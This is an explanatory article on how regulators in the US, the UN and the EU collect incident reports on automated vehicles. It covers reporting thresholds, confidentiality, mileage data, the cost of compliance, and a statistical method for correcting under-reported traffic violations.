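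According to Consumer Reports, the draft that NHTSA published in January 2026 distinguishes three kinds of report. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, submits short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodically reports broader trends. The draft uses injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that need towing as thresholds for the more serious classes of occurrence.

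The list of reportable occurrences goes beyond crashes. During the final negotiations in spring 2026, it included failure to meet the regulation's requirements for the driving system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One of those requirements, in the January draft, was that the system "shall comply with traffic rules". Read together, the two provisions would make illegally passing a school bus reportable even if the car hit nobody. If authorities apply them this way, they will get reports of a kind of failure that the US order leaves out.

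The type of report would still matter. A short-term report about the first few violations could lead an authority to ask for a restriction at school times, but a periodic report might arrive after the developer had replaced the software. The manufacturer can report only what it knows, so it may not report a smooth violation until someone complains.

Software updates also make oversight harder, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A system that adjusts itself in use is even harder to oversee, because two cars with the same version number may behave differently. Reports on such a system would have to include its current settings as well as its version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group listed system updates, thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring as topics for further work in May 2026, and it expects at least two rounds of amendments,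 with final drafts due by January 2029.

The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, which also requires manufacturers to report on their vehicles in service. According to EUR-Lex, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. UN Regulation No. 185 covers fully automated vehicles too, but it also covers cars whose driver has to take over on request, such as those with BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which the EU regulation leaves out. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the UN regulation into its approval system soon.

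### Aviation, medical devices and the AI Act

Aviation authorities collect reports of many events that cause no damage. European law requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report certain occurrences, such as two aircraft coming too close together, generally within 72 hours. It also protects people who report their own honest mistakes. In the United States, pilots can send voluntary reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. These systems depend on trained people who see what happened and have a reason to report it, and a driverless car has no such person on board. Regulators could protect remote assistants and engineers who report problems, but the company would still own most of the evidence, and it has more to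 lose from a report than a pilot with immunity does.

Medical device rules, which cover devices with and without AI, also rely on reports from people outside the manufacturer. In Austria, health professionals must immediately report serious incidents to the regulator and inform the manufacturer, according to BASG's *Medical devices vigilance*. EU law counts an incident as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so a near miss can qualify. Reporting by health professionals works well for an insulin pump that delivers an obviously wrong dose, but less well for a learned component that has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients, because no single nurse sees enough cases to notice. EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a gradual decline if users recognise the incidents and tell the manufacturer.

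The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI systems after sale, but it leaves cars, aircraft and drones to their own sectors' laws. Many medical devices fall under the Act if an independent body must assess them before sale, including insulin pumps that use AI to set doses. Whether the Act covers robots depends on how it divides its duties with the EU's machinery law. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

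### Burden and thresholds

NHTSA estimates that complying with the amended order takes about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. The estimate for the previous version was 31,319 hours. Some commenters questioned the estimates, but the agency kept them because they are averages and many reports describe simple crashes. The figure covers preparing and submitting reports, and a company that has to search its recordings for violations would have additional work.

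The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported the GTR but worried that American manufacturers would have to report the same event under several systems. It also considered the draft's thresholds too broad, because "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and an automated car may need towing after minor damage to a sensor. The association recommended copying the US order's thresholds instead.

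The bandage example is a fair objection, and the US order avoids the problem by requiring that someone went to hospital. But the order also uses towing as a threshold for automated cars, so copying it wouldn't resolve the association's other complaint. Regulators can deal with duplication by accepting one report for several purposes. Carmakers would then describe the crash once, although they might still have to add details that only some authorities need.

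Traffic rules are harder to turn into reporting thresholds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that American traffic laws differ between states and cities and often require judgement. Briefly crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down van, for example, may be illegal but sensible. If companies had to report every such case, dangerous violations would be harder to find in the reports.

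The AAMVA (2026), an association of the American authorities that license drivers and register vehicles, takes the opposite position. It wants cars to obey all local traffic laws and proposes an international database of violations and other safety incidents. The database would help when the same failure occurs in several countries, because each authority might see only one or two cases. The two positions are compatible for violations that leave little room for judgement, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed motorway lane. Authorities could require individual reports of these violations and only yearly totals of minor ones.

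### Confidentiality

Reports can contain trade secrets and personal information, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation lists both among its concerns about the GTR. NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month after removing personal details and anything companies claim as confidential business information. It limits what companies can claim, and told them in advance that it would publish the rest.

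State and city authorities see the same redacted reports as the public, because federal law doesn't allow NHTSA to give them the confidential parts. NHTSA also wants national rules to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state requirements. Consumer Reports responds that federal reporting should be a minimum, and that states and cities should keep the power to collect their own data. The school-bus case supports this position, since much of the evidence came from two school districts.

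Companies can more easily justify keeping the list of detected objects or the software's planned path secret, because a competitor could learn something from them. A competitor is unlikely to learn much from the number of school buses a fleet passed illegally. The AAMVA wants companies to publish such totals, along with near misses, takeovers and a summary of the safety case without confidential information.

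### Counts without mileage

The US order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates from the public reports. Since the 2025 amendments, a company with no crashes doesn't have to send a report, so outsiders can't tell whether it drove safely or just drove very little.

Consumer Reports argues that crash counts alone can't support an informed judgement of safety, and asks for the miles driven with the system on. It also wants reports to include whether the car asked someone to take over and whether a remote assistant was involved. The information about remote assistance would have mattered for the Austin violation of January 2026, when a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

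NHTSA answers that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. A single crash can reveal a defect however many miles the fleet has driven, and the agency can request mileage during an investigation. That answer is reasonable for choosing which crashes to examine, but less convincing for noticing that a fleet is getting worse, because a rise from 10 crashes to 20 is alarming unless mileage also doubled.

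NHTSA also says that adding mileage would change the focus and burden of the order. The extra work would probably be modest. If a monthly mileage report took as long to file as a crash report, requiring one from each of the 67 companies that report on automated driving would add 1,608 hours a year, or 8% more than the current total. For school buses, the agency would need the number of encounters, which are harder to count than miles.

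### Companies that look harder

A reporting duty can put the companies that monitor their fleets best at a disadvantage. For example, two fleets might each commit 100 school-bus violations. One company reviews random samples of its recordings and finds 80, while the other waits for complaints and learns of 20. If both report honestly, the careful company looks four times as dangerous and may decide to monitor less carefully.

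The US order limits this problem for crashes, because a company must act on information from any source and police reports often exist anyway. NHTSA also compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints to check for crashes that companies left out. Violations without a crash leave fewer outside records, so the number a company reports depends more on its own monitoring.

An authority can correct for the difference if it has an independent source, such as cameras on school buses. Let C be the number of violations the company found, E the number the cameras found, and B the number that both found. The estimated total is

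N = C · E / B

Suppose the cameras record 50 violations in each fleet. The careful company had already found 40 of its 50, and the other company had found 10 of its 50. The estimates are 80 × 50 / 40 = 100 and 20 × 50 / 10 = 100, so the two fleets now look equally safe. The share of violations on camera that each company had already found, 80% or 20%, also measures how good its monitoring is. An authority could publish this share next to the count.

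The formula assumes that a company is no more likely to find a violation that the cameras caught than one they missed. If the company and the cameras both catch daytime violations easily but miss most of those in the dark, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. A company could also search harder on routes where it knows buses carry cameras. The authority can reduce this problem by not announcing which buses have cameras, and by also checking a random sample of the company's recordings.
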